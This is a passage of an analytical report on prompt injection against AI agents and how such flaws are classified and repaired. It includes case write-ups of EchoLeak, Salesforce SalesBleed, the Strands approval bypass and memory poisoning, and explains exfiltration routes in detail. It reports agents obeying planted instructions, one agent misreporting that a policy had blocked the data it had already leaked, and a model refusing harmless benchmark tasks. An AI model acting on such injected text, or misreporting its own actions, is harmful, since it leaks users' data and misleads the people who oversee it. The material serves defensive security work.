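4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a set of rules and allows or denies the call.

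*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains why the fourth step is necessary. The first three stop a hostile calendar entry from adding a command to email a stranger, because the program was complete before anything processed the entry. They don't protect the values that the program handles. If the program had to look up the boss's address in a message, a stranger could supply their own address and receive the schedule. The rules can block this, because the stranger isn't on the list of people who may read the schedule.

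Peters-Gill and colleagues define the security guarantee, control-flow integrity, as confining the agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The guarantee holds however easily the models are misled, as long as the interpreter has no bugs. It doesn't ensure that the data is true. The boss may still receive a false schedule, and an invented approval could still trigger a travel refund if the plan allows for one.

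*The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns of CaMeL with and without the rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With them, the interpreter blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. In the task about following a file's instructions, the planning model did what the user had asked by writing a loop that would carry out whatever the file said, which undid the separation.

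### A leak between two secure agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when agents delegate work to each other. They built a team of three agents, all running CaMeL without the optional rules. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A hostile database entry contained an instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

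The first two agents to act followed their plans exactly. The orchestrator then joined a fixed phrase about sending a summary to Julie with the summary, and passed the result to the messaging agent. That agent treated all of it as its user's request, so its planning model received the hostile text in the summary as a trusted instruction. It sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if agents can pass the results of one tool to another, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has some request that leads to the same failure.

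The fix splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to these values by name but never receives the values themselves. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Much like a parameterised query, the fix sends the instruction and the data separately. It adds a way to distinguish them at the boundary between the two agents, though not within the model itself, and a reviewer can confirm this boundary by reading the interpreter's code.

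In the adapted AgentDojo tests, attacks on five models succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the divided messages. Every attack that got past the individual agents used boundary laundering. These results look much better than the 138 successes out of 141, even though neither test used CaMeL's rules. The most likely reason is that the two sets of attacks differ, with few of the AgentDojo attacks altering values inside a legitimate plan.

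On a second benchmark of 112 professional tasks, securing each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Dividing the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Part of the difficulty was that the planning model had to write a program before seeing any data. It couldn't look at an example of a tool's output and adjust, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format.

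### When a missing safeguard is a flaw

These designs help with cases like the email assistant, in which every component did its job and a contract still reached a stranger. Once a workable safeguard exists, an investigator can point to its absence. The team of three agents lacks a check that keeps tool output out of instructions. An investigator can describe that flaw without the term "prompt injection", and it has a known repair even if Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

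Whether a defence is "workable" depends on the product, however. A customer service chatbot that only ever sends people to one of a dozen help pages can use the action-selector pattern and lose almost nothing. If its supplier instead gives the model free use of a web tool, it's fair to call the result a design flaw. In a general office assistant, full CaMeL might make 13 to 22 more tasks in every hundred fail, and few customers would buy such a product. The supplier could reasonably call leaving it out a trade-off, but would have a harder time explaining why the assistant sends mail to new addresses without approval, which is much easier to prevent.

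The absence of a known defence should count as a vulnerability only if the defence would uphold a policy that the product states or implies, without making this kind of product too much less useful. If every missing defence counted, every product would have dozens of vulnerabilities. Whether a defence meets this test can change over time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost less from the restrictions, so a safeguard that reduces usefulness too much today may be standard in two years. A product without it could then acquire a vulnerability even though the product hadn't changed. The CVE rule on changed circumstances already allows for this.

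### Injection rates in 2026

Attack success rates for the best models have fallen a long way, but they vary widely with the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and a February 2026 VentureBeat article give figures from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' safety and abilities.

| Source | Setting | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
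| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Team of agents without CaMeL, 949 attacks | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| | | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Shaw | Single agent, 43 attacks | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3% |
| The Decoder | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| VentureBeat | Coding, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
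| | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| | The same, by the 200th attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are the most instructive because the model was apparently immune in the coding test and easy to attack in the screen test. The screen figures were measured without Anthropic's additional safeguards, which reduced the last figure to 57.1%. A customer who knew only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using an assistant that clicks through web pages. Later models have improved further. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

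Some low attack success rates have causes other than resistance to attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, perhaps because it had learned to associate the benchmark with attacks. Sample sizes are also often small. Shaw's 2.3% is one success in 43, and he calculates that reliably detecting even a drop from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks in each group. Attackers who adapt to a defence usually do better than a fixed set of attacks would suggest.

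### What "reproducible" means for an unreliable exploit

A supplier who receives a report normally tries to reproduce the flaw. With the SQL search page, the same input returns the whole table every time. But a prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed, so suppliers have to decide how often it must work to count as reproducible. OpenAI, for instance, has set a threshold of 50% for some reports.

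Ten trials are too few to apply such a threshold. If a finder reports that an attack worked seven times out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. Even at a true rate of 50%, seven or more successes would occur about 17% of the time, since 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten results contain at least seven. Conversely, an attack that works 60% of the time will succeed in fewer than five of ten trials about one time in six, so a supplier who tried it ten times might reject a valid report. A hundred trials are far more informative, because at a true rate of 50%, seventy or more successes would occur only about once in 25,000 such experiments.

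A threshold also has little to do with what an attacker needs. If an attack works 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. A flaw that a supplier's tester would probably miss in ten trials can therefore be practical to exploit.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones often aren't. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 through the screen had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, but they needed 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. An attacker may therefore gain little by persisting against one well-protected assistant. But sending one email to each of 300 different companies can still be expected to produce about three successes if the average rate is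 1%, whether every assistant fails occasionally or a few fail every time.

For an injection, "reproducible" should mean that another tester can repeat the experiment and get a similar success rate. The finder needs to give the model version, its settings, the number of trials and what counted as success. Even this may not be enough for a hosted product, because the supplier can replace the model between the report and the retest.

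Finders can avoid much of this trouble when the flaw is in the surrounding software. They can supply the harmful output directly, as Mellafe Zuvic did with the payout account, and check whether the software acts on it. An application that loads any image its model links to, or that acts without an approval step, will do so on every run. The injection rate then affects the risk that an attack will succeed, but the flaw is as reproducible as the one in the search page. Finders can't use this method when they report a flaw in the model, because the injection rate is then the main evidence of the flaw.

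## Reported cases in prompts, retrieval and displayed output

Finders and suppliers have published several cases in which a stranger's text got private data out of a commercial product. These cases can be compared by who controlled the input, which policy the attack broke, what the supplier or finder named as the flaw, and what the repair changed. Suppliers usually name the flaw in public, but many don't describe the repair.

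### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an office worker's questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, privately told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending a single email. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

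The attacker could email an employee but had no access to Copilot. The email contained instructions for the model, worded so that Microsoft's prompt injection classifier missed them. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and the retrieval step added it to the model's input, next to internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's chat window tried to load the image, the request sent those details to the attacker without the employee having to click anything.

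Two safeguards should have stopped that request. Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but Willison (2025) explains in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that Microsoft had forgotten a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat windows turn into formatted text. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address passed to it.

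The attack violated the simple policy that people outside a company may not read its files. Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for this. Willison doubts it needs a new name, because models have never been able to take the source of a text into account. The ordinary access rule is enough to classify the case.

The location of the flaw is less obvious. Microsoft's CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, attributes the leak to "AI command injection", which places the flaw in the prompt, where a stranger's text worked as a command. Reddy and Gujral also blame retrieval, because they think software should never combine outside email with a user's question and internal documents. Willison points to a forgotten link format, which would place the flaw in the display of output.

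All three descriptions fit the same attack, but each requires a different repair. Microsoft could fix the display by adding a format to a filter and closing the Teams route. Fixing retrieval would mean leaving out mail that the employee might need, and nobody knows how to fix the prompt completely.

The CVE rules give some reason to treat the display flaw as the vulnerability. Under the rule on detectors, the classifier's failure to recognise a reworded email would usually not be a vulnerability. The link filter's task was easier, because an answer either contains an outside link or it doesn't. The filter didn't cover a format that the chat window displayed, and a reviewer could find that mistake by reading the code.

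Microsoft's choice of weakness type is ambiguous. According to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's record listed CWE-77, command injection, until February 2026, when the broader CWE-74 replaced it. CWE-74's title refers to output used by a "downstream component", which could mean the prompt on its way to the model or the model's answer on its way to the chat window. Microsoft didn't use CWE-1427, the entry for badly constructed prompts, although MITRE had added it seven months before the record was published.

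Microsoft and NVD also rated the flaw's severity differently, at 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. Both count a high loss of confidentiality, but only Microsoft adds a small loss of integrity and treats the harm as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. Part of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and the files it reads are counted as one component or two.

The CVE record doesn't describe the repair. In its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that users didn't need to do anything, and that it had issued the identifier for transparency. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked format from outside content, and that customers reportedly have options to keep external messages out of certain contexts. Neither change makes the model better at telling a stranger's words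 from the employee's. Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them, but the experiments on role tags suggest this would be a weak defense by itself.

They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. That seems too strong, because Microsoft knew of no real attack, and Willison had already seen simpler versions in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of the earlier cases, a flaw in Copilot itself that Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user still had to click the link.

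### Private issues in GitLab

Teams use GitLab to store source code and to discuss bugs and plans in threads called issues, some of which are private. In February 2025, GitLab published CVE-2024-3303. According to the CVE record, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue.

GitLab's description doesn't identify the text that the attacker controlled. The severity details in CIRCL's copy narrow it down a little, since the attacker needed a low-privilege account and another user had to take part. The policy is clearer here than in EchoLeak because the attacker read an issue that someone had explicitly marked as private.

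GitLab filed CVE-2024-3303 under CWE-1427, which attributes the flaw to how the product built its prompt. CWE-1427 didn't exist when GitLab reserved the CVE identifier in April 2024, so if GitLab had published sooner, it would have needed a different label. NVD's analysts used the code for insufficient information instead of choosing a weakness type, and yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* copies their entry. The two classifications are compatible, because GitLab's engineers know their own code and NVD had only one sentence to work from.

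GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, and the record's recommended solution is to upgrade to one of these or a later version. The EchoLeak record is less useful to customers because it has a dash in place of a version number. But the two detailed reports linked from the GitLab record are closed to the public, so readers can't tell whether GitLab rewrote the prompt, kept private issues out of retrieval or blocked the route by which the text escaped. Anyone who calls it a prompt flaw is therefore relying on GitLab's description.

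Naming the prompt is more justified in another CIRCL record. In October 2025 the security company Tenable reported that Windsurf, a coding tool, added file names to the user's prompt, so a person could give the model instructions by naming a file. The record identifies both the untrusted input and the place where the software mixed it with the user's words, so a developer would know where to start.

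Omer Mayraz discovered that GitLab's chatbot, Duo, could leak private source code through images displayed in its answers, a flaw Willison described in May 2025. The flaw resembles the image-loading bug in Thacker's hypothetical email application.

### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, a form on their public website for potential customers. Whatever a visitor types becomes a record called a lead, so anyone on the internet can write text that an agent may read.

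In September 2025, Noma Security demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak, in which instructions in a sales lead made Salesforce's Agentforce agent leak customer data. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, described it to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce responded by securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited and enforcing a list of approved addresses, called Trusted URLs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Agentforce's chat software replaces every address that isn't on the list with a fixed label before displaying an answer, so the browser can't load it.

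A year later Zenity Labs, a security research team, found a way around the list and published the attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker again submitted a lead with hidden instructions and waited for the agent to process it. The agent then looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out, without a click or a stolen password.

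Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report, that the check against the list mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so certain outside addresses got through. After the data had left, the agent might even tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content. Zenity found a second route through Slack, a workplace chat program that automatically fetches linked pages to show a preview. A third problem lay in the tool permissions, which let the agent post messages in Slack without approval.

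The implicit policy is that the public may submit leads but not read the company's accounts. No access check failed. The Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) notes that the agent in Zenity's tests could read accounts as well as leads and used permissions it legitimately had.

三村 also reports that SalesBleed has no CVE identifier, so there is no CVE record in which Salesforce names the flaw. Zenity's researchers blame a combination of features: the agent reads records from outsiders, displays links and images, and has access to sensitive data. Willison calls almost the same combination the "lethal trifecta". The combination explains well why these attacks recur, but it would make a poor entry in a vulnerability record, because companies buy Agentforce to read leads and look up accounts. The faulty address check is a better candidate because Salesforce could correct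 it without taking anything away from customers.

Poireault writes that Salesforce remediated the issues by fixing the address check on 18 August. That can only be true of the leak through the check, because Antipov and 三村 both write that the full repair was confirmed on 21 September, after Salesforce had also started requiring approval before its agents posted in Slack. The two repairs fixed different flaws, which should probably get separate identifiers under the CVE rules.

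Salesforce does assign identifiers to flaws of this kind in other products. In November 2025 it filed several under CWE-1427, including one in Agentforce Vibes Extension, according to the records at CIRCL. Customers can see from that record which versions are affected. SalesBleed may have no record because Salesforce itself fixed the flaw, but Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak itself and published a record for it.

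### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Example | How an attack can still succeed | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming text | Copilot | The attacker rewords the message or uses a format the filter doesn't cover | Little, unless the filter removes honest content |
| Keep outsiders' text out of retrieval | Optional in Copilot | An employee copies the text into an internal file | Answers that draw on clients' messages |
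| Remove unapproved addresses before display | Agentforce | The check has a bug, or an approved site forwards the request | Useful links to sites that aren't on the list |
| Display no links | Amazon Q for Business, according to *Trust No AI* | The data leaves through a tool | Links to sources |

Blocking outbound requests seems the most dependable of these, because it works even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. It is also the easiest to test, because a tester doesn't have to fool the model first.

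A block on web requests has to cover every program that can make them. In EchoLeak, the browser's restrictions were sound, but a Teams service made the request on its behalf. In SalesBleed, Slack's previews could also send data out. Approving a whole domain is risky too, because it means trusting every service that runs there. Even a perfect block would not stop a hostile lead from making the agent write a false summary, and PromptArmor notes that tool calls need other defences, such as a person's approval.

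Restricting retrieval also protects against false summaries, because the stranger's text never reaches the model. This suits an assistant that answers questions about internal policy and rarely needs outside mail, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to process leads. Salesforce's customers could instead limit what else the agent can read while it handles a lead, though an agent that can't look up related accounts is less helpful to a salesperson.

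PromptArmor also recommends masking, in which software replaces names, card numbers and other sensitive details with placeholders before the model receives them, so the model can't leak them. But Salesforce turned masking off for Agentforce because it slowed the agents down and many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent asked to find accounts similar to a given one needs the details that masking would hide.

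### Flaws that never reach a record

These cases don't show how common such flaws are. Researchers tend to pick well-known products and publish the attacks that work, so there is no count of the assistants that withstood an attack or were never tested. Agentforce leaked through the same web form twice in about a year, which suggests that a first repair often leaves other routes open, but two incidents in one product are too few to estimate how often this happens.

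It is equally hard to know how many flaws went unreported. Suppliers can fix hosted assistants without announcing it, and EchoLeak is on the public record because Microsoft chose to put it there. Statements that nobody exploited a flaw are also less reliable than they sound. In EchoLeak, the attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the hostile email, so a victim would have had little reason to complain, and Microsoft would have had to find any attack in its own logs.

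Existing records can mislead people who rely on them. OpenCVE lists no vendor fix for EchoLeak, although Microsoft repaired it before the record existed. In November 2026, eighteen months after the repair, GCVE still showed an automated forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation. Titles can mislead too, since Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers a different flaw but has exactly the same title as EchoLeak's advisory.

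### When a leaked system prompt is a leak

In EchoLeak, the GitLab case and SalesBleed, the attacker obtained data that clearly belonged to someone else. Cases where a user persuades a chatbot to reveal its system prompt are harder to classify. The user controls the input and is the only one to see the output. Whether they have broken a policy depends mostly on what the prompt contains.

A customer who extracts a database password from the prompt of a shop's assistant has obtained a secret, because the shop's rules don't allow customers to have it, even if the prompt doesn't include that rule. The shop has to change the password as well as move it out of the prompt.

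If a system prompt only tells the assistant to be polite and keep its answers short, there may be no policy to break. Suppliers also publish some system prompts, and someone who extracts a published prompt gains nothing. In May 2025, Willison mentioned writing about both the public and the leaked prompts for Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

Suppliers sometimes want to keep a prompt's ordinary wording confidential because they spent months refining it and don't want competitors to copy it. Disclosure then breaks a policy and causes a loss, so the CVE definition can apply, as it did to the REMS chat assistant. But the loss is usually small, and customers can do nothing about it. A supplier can judge how serious a disclosure is by asking whether publishing the prompt would force it to change anything else, such as a password. If so, the prompt held a real secret. Otherwise, the supplier has lost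 at most some commercial advantage.

A prompt may also contain a rule that protects something else, such as an instruction to show salary records only to managers. Reading the rule does no harm by itself, but the records are at risk if the rule is all that keeps other employees from seeing them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions and recommend systems that deny access by default. An employee who gets the assistant to show a colleague's salary has broken the policy even if they never saw the prompt. The vulnerability is the missing access check, which would exist even if the prompt had stayed secret.

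## Reported cases in tool authorisation, memory and orchestration

In EchoLeak and SalesBleed, researchers got private data out of a product. An agent with tools can also run programs, delete files or change the data it stores in memory about another customer, and developers limit these actions with ordinary code. In several cases that suppliers and researchers published in 2026, the mistake was in that code, and the supplier could fix it without changing the model.

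### An approval that the model could skip

Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, includes a tool called `python_repl` that runs Python code on the computer hosting the agent. This is dangerous, so the tool first asks the person running the agent to approve the code. In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed that an attacker could get code to run without this approval.

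The tool has a setting that turns off the approval request. A second tool, `batch`, lets the model call several tools at once, and it passed this setting to the first tool if the model included it. An attacker whose text influenced the model could therefore turn off the approval request and run their own code. Since version 0.8.5, the tool takes the setting only from the operator's configuration of the host computer, which tool calls cannot change.

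This is a vulnerability by any reading of the CVE definition. The tool is supposed to run code only after the operator agrees, but an outsider could run code without that approval and take over the computer. If the operator had approved harmful code written by the model, the result might have been just as bad, but it would not have been a flaw in the product because the approval step would have worked as designed. It would also not be a flaw if the operator had knowingly turned off the approval step, because the CVE rules exclude well-documented changes by an authorised user.

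Amazon filed the flaw under CWE-1427, the entry for badly constructed prompts, according to the record at CIRCL. Judging by the repair, a label for faulty authorisation would better help developers see what to look for. The repair changed who may operate the setting but not how the product builds prompts, and the model is as easy to fool as before.

AWS had used such a label a few weeks earlier. *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a tool for web requests. Operators could restrict a credential to a list of approved sites, but the model could choose the proxy, an intermediate server, for the request. *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes almost the same consent bypass as the one in `python_repl`, in a tool that runs operating-system commands. A fourth bulletin, *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), covers the memory tools. AWS published all four between 31 July and 25 August, and all four arose because a tool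 let the model fill in a security setting.

| Tool | What the model could set | Name in the bulletin's title |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The proxy for a request | Incorrect authorization |
| Operating-system commands | Whether to ask for approval | Prompt injection |
| Memory (three tools) | Whose memories to use | Insecure direct object reference |
| Python code | Whether to ask for approval | Consent bypass |

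A developer who saw only these names would be unlikely to guess that one review of the tools' inputs could have found all four flaws. Separate identifiers still make sense because Amazon fixed the flaws in different versions. Amazon had released the fix for operating-system commands by 3 August, but the same bypass still worked in `python_repl` for about three more weeks.

Like the names, the severity scores are inconsistent. OSV's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the command tool's flaw 7.5 out of 10, while Amazon gives the flaw in `python_repl` 9.2. The only difference between the ratings is that the attack on the command tool is rated as needing somebody besides the attacker to take an active part. But both attacks can begin when an agent processes a stranger's text in the course of its work. It isn't obvious whether the person who gave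 the agent that work has "interacted" with the attack, and different judgements about this seem to account for the whole gap.

Other developers have made the same mistake. CIRCL reproduces an October 2026 record for MoviePilot, an open-source program whose assistant reads web pages and torrent descriptions. MoviePilot blocks dangerous commands unless they come with a confirmation, but the model could supply the confirmation itself. The assistant also ran with administrator rights. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and lists no fixed version.

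An attacker can also fake an approval without fooling a model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes Manifold Security's examination of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. As in Strands, the software accepted something other than the user's consent as proof of consent. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who have allowed Claude to act without asking.

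### A coding agent with its user's permissions

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service in which companies store source code, track bugs and run automated builds. Developers can connect a coding agent to it through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Underhill (July 2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that instructions hidden in Azure DevOps could make such an agent access sensitive data, using the permissions of the developer who had asked it to review somebody's work.

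Each request in the attack used access that the developer really had, and the attack didn't skip an approval or change a setting. It still broke the simple policy that a person who can write in one project has no right to read the reviewer's other projects. The weakness, which is harder to identify than in Strands, is that the agent keeps all of the reviewer's access while it handles text from someone with much less.

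*Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Britain's environment department, Defra, describes this risk and gives the example of a bug report with a hidden command to delete a repository. It also warns of a confused deputy, but uses the term for a different attack, in which a malicious script on the developer's own machine sends commands to the server.

When Microsoft released a hosted version of the server in August, one of its engineers, Farhan Shahnewaz, presented the same arrangement as a strength. He wrote that the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions, according to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), and said this answers the first question every security team asks. Inherited permissions do keep developers from using the agent to get at data they shouldn't have, but they don't stop an outsider from using the developer's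 access through the agent, which was the problem described in the July report.

The server's only protection against hostile text was spotlighting, which marks outside content so that the model can recognise it as data. Underhill reports that it covered only some of the server's tools and would not have been a complete fix anyway. Microsoft found a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent as part of a project's automated builds. The software could withhold the build's passwords and keys from programs that the agent started through some of its tools, but other routes lacked this protection, so outsiders who could comment on the project might have obtained those secrets. A vulnerability record can describe a partial safeguard more precisely than it can describe the agent's tendency to obey comments, because a reviewer can list the tools and see which ones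 the safeguard misses.

Administrators can limit the damage by restricting which parts of Azure DevOps the agent may reach, as Defra notes. A more ambitious proposal, published in SC Media, would have each tool check that the user asked for an action, as well as that the agent is allowed to perform it. The model could prepare a change, but a separate step would compare it with a record of the session before carrying it out. The argument is that an attacker who confuses the model still can't change the session record. That holds only if the model can't write to the record, and the Strands bulletins show how easily a model can end up with access to this kind of control. The check also needs a fairly specific request to compare against, since a request like "Review this change" could justify reading almost any file.

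### Dropping the model's privileges

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it processes. This rule would have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, because an agent reviewing an outsider's contribution could have read only what the outsider could read. That access would be enough for many reviews, which need only the contribution and the project around it.

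An email assistant is a harder test. A stranger can send the worker a message but can't read the mailbox or write in the worker's name. So while the model processes the stranger's message, it may tell the worker something, such as a summary of the message, but do very little else. It can't forward a contract, and the software shouldn't place the contract in the same input, because the stranger has no right to read it. This restriction would have stopped EchoLeak, since the input would have contained nothing confidential to leak.

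The worker next asks for a summary of the morning's mail, twelve messages from twelve people, none of whom may read what the others wrote. Under a strict reading, the software must summarise each message in a separate call and use fixed code to join the results, much like the map-reduce design pattern. The worker gets a usable list, but the assistant can't point out that one client's account of a meeting contradicts another's, because no single call may process both.

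Replies cause more trouble. If the worker asks the assistant to accept a stranger's invitation and attach the company's standard terms, the worker's authority covers both actions. But the model must get the date and address from the stranger's message, and the rule doesn't specify when the worker's privileges return. If they return as soon as the worker types the request, the stranger's words are still in the sequence and can influence what the model sends. Waiting until the software has removed those words would leave the model without the invitation. A developer could have the model draft the reply and the worker send it, which follows the rule but relies on the worker to check the draft properly.

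The software also has to identify who wrote each part of a message. When a colleague forwards a stranger's message, the colleague has broad rights and the stranger has none. The safe choice is to give the forwarded text only the stranger's rights, but this works only if the software can tell which sentences the colleague wrote.

The rule therefore removes the least functionality where a job needs outsiders' text or powerful tools but not both. AWS applied a simple version of it in its temporary advice for `python_repl`, telling operators to keep the tool away from any agent that processes untrusted content. In a general email assistant, full compliance would remove much of what customers pay for, so a supplier that falls short of it hasn't necessarily shipped a vulnerability. David C applies the same idea less strictly, advising developers to assume that the worst outcome of an injection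 is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. If a supplier would never let a stranger operate a tool directly, and its product works well enough without that tool, the supplier will struggle to justify giving it to an agent that reads strangers' email.

### Whose memories the agent uses

The privilege rule fails silently when the software saves text the model wrote while its privileges were low, because nothing marks that text as untrusted in later sessions.

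AWS explains that the Strands memory flaw affected companies that run one agent for many customers. Three memory tools separated customers' memories only by a label, which the model filled in. A logged-in customer could word a request so that the model supplied another customer's label, and could then read, alter or delete that customer's memories or plant false ones. Some versions of the tools also let the model choose the database connection, so an attacker could redirect the memory store to their own database.

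AWS's bulletin calls the flaw an "insecure direct object reference", an old name for a familiar mistake in websites. A customer changes the account number in a request, and the site shows the other account because nobody wrote a check. Here the request went through a model, but the attack could work without confusing it. The attacker was the agent's legitimate user, and a model that does as its user asks might simply comply, so training it to resist strangers' instructions wouldn't address the problem. Fixed code can instead take the customer's identity from the login. AWS similarly advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to version 0.8.3 to use the tools only where every request belongs to one fixed label.

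Planting a false memory, as this attack does, is usually called memory poisoning. A false memory is a security matter when someone could write to a memory they had no right to change, and the change affects what the system does for another person. False memories can also arise without a vulnerability, since the model may have misunderstood the worker, or the worker may have told it something untrue. The assistant will then give poor answers even though no one has broken a rule.

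### Why a false memory is hard to remove

An ordinary injection has to succeed while the hostile text is in the model's input, but a stored one, written only once, can succeed in any later session that retrieves it. If a planted memory misleads the model in 2% of sessions, independently each time, a worker who uses the assistant fifty times has about a 64% chance of being misled at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real sessions won't be independent, because a memory about payments matters only when somebody asks about payments, but the attacker can wait for that.

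The harm can also grow after the attack. A false bank account number in an assistant's memory does little harm while the assistant can only answer questions. If the company later connects a payment tool, the assistant may use that number to send money to a thief, without any further action from the attacker. CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity, hardly reflects this. Its base score is the same whether a false memory lasts a minute or a year. An optional field describes how a system recovers from an attack, but it doesn't affect the score, and Amazon left it undefined in its record for `python_repl`.

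Deleting a hostile source may not undo its effects. For example, someone posing as a supplier might email a false account number, leading the assistant to save a note that the supplier has changed banks. If the security team later deletes the email, the note remains, and a search for the attacker's phrasing won't find it because the assistant used its own words. By then the assistant may also have used the note in a summary of outstanding invoices and saved a second note from that summary, which would remain even if the first were deleted. To undo all of this, the software must have recorded the source of every memory and which memories came from which. Without those records, the company can restore an earlier copy of the whole memory store, but it will lose any genuine memories the assistant has added since.

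In the Strands case, the attacker could write directly into another customer's memories, so there might be no hostile document to delete. AWS tells operators to upgrade but not how to find existing false entries, which a new version of the tools would not normally remove. Such an entry would carry the victim's own label, so it would look like one of the victim's memories.

The missing check was the vulnerability, and the upgrade removes it. A false memory left behind is damage caused through that vulnerability, and it can keep a customer's assistant compromised after the upgrade. Suppliers should therefore explain in advisories about memory flaws how to remove false memories as well as how to upgrade.

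Shared text can spread the same kind of harm to many people at once. Context7 supplies documentation to coding agents and let people attach custom instructions to it. According to the record at CIRCL, an attacker could plant instructions that made other people's agents steal passwords or delete files when asked for help with a software library. A developer who deleted the damaged project and started again would receive the same instructions with the next request. The flaw became public in March 2026 but had no published CVE record until August.

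### One edit permission on Google's agent platform

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots. Developers can write a bot's instructions in ordinary language and add blocks of Python code, which Google's servers run during conversations. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, showed that someone with permission to edit one such bot could take control of others.

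All the bots in a customer's project that used these code blocks shared a single environment on Google's servers. Code from one bot could alter the environment's system software, which handled every other bot's conversations. An attacker could then read what people told the bots and make the bots send messages, such as a request to enter a password again. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) notes that companies use the service in finance and health care as well as for ordinary support.

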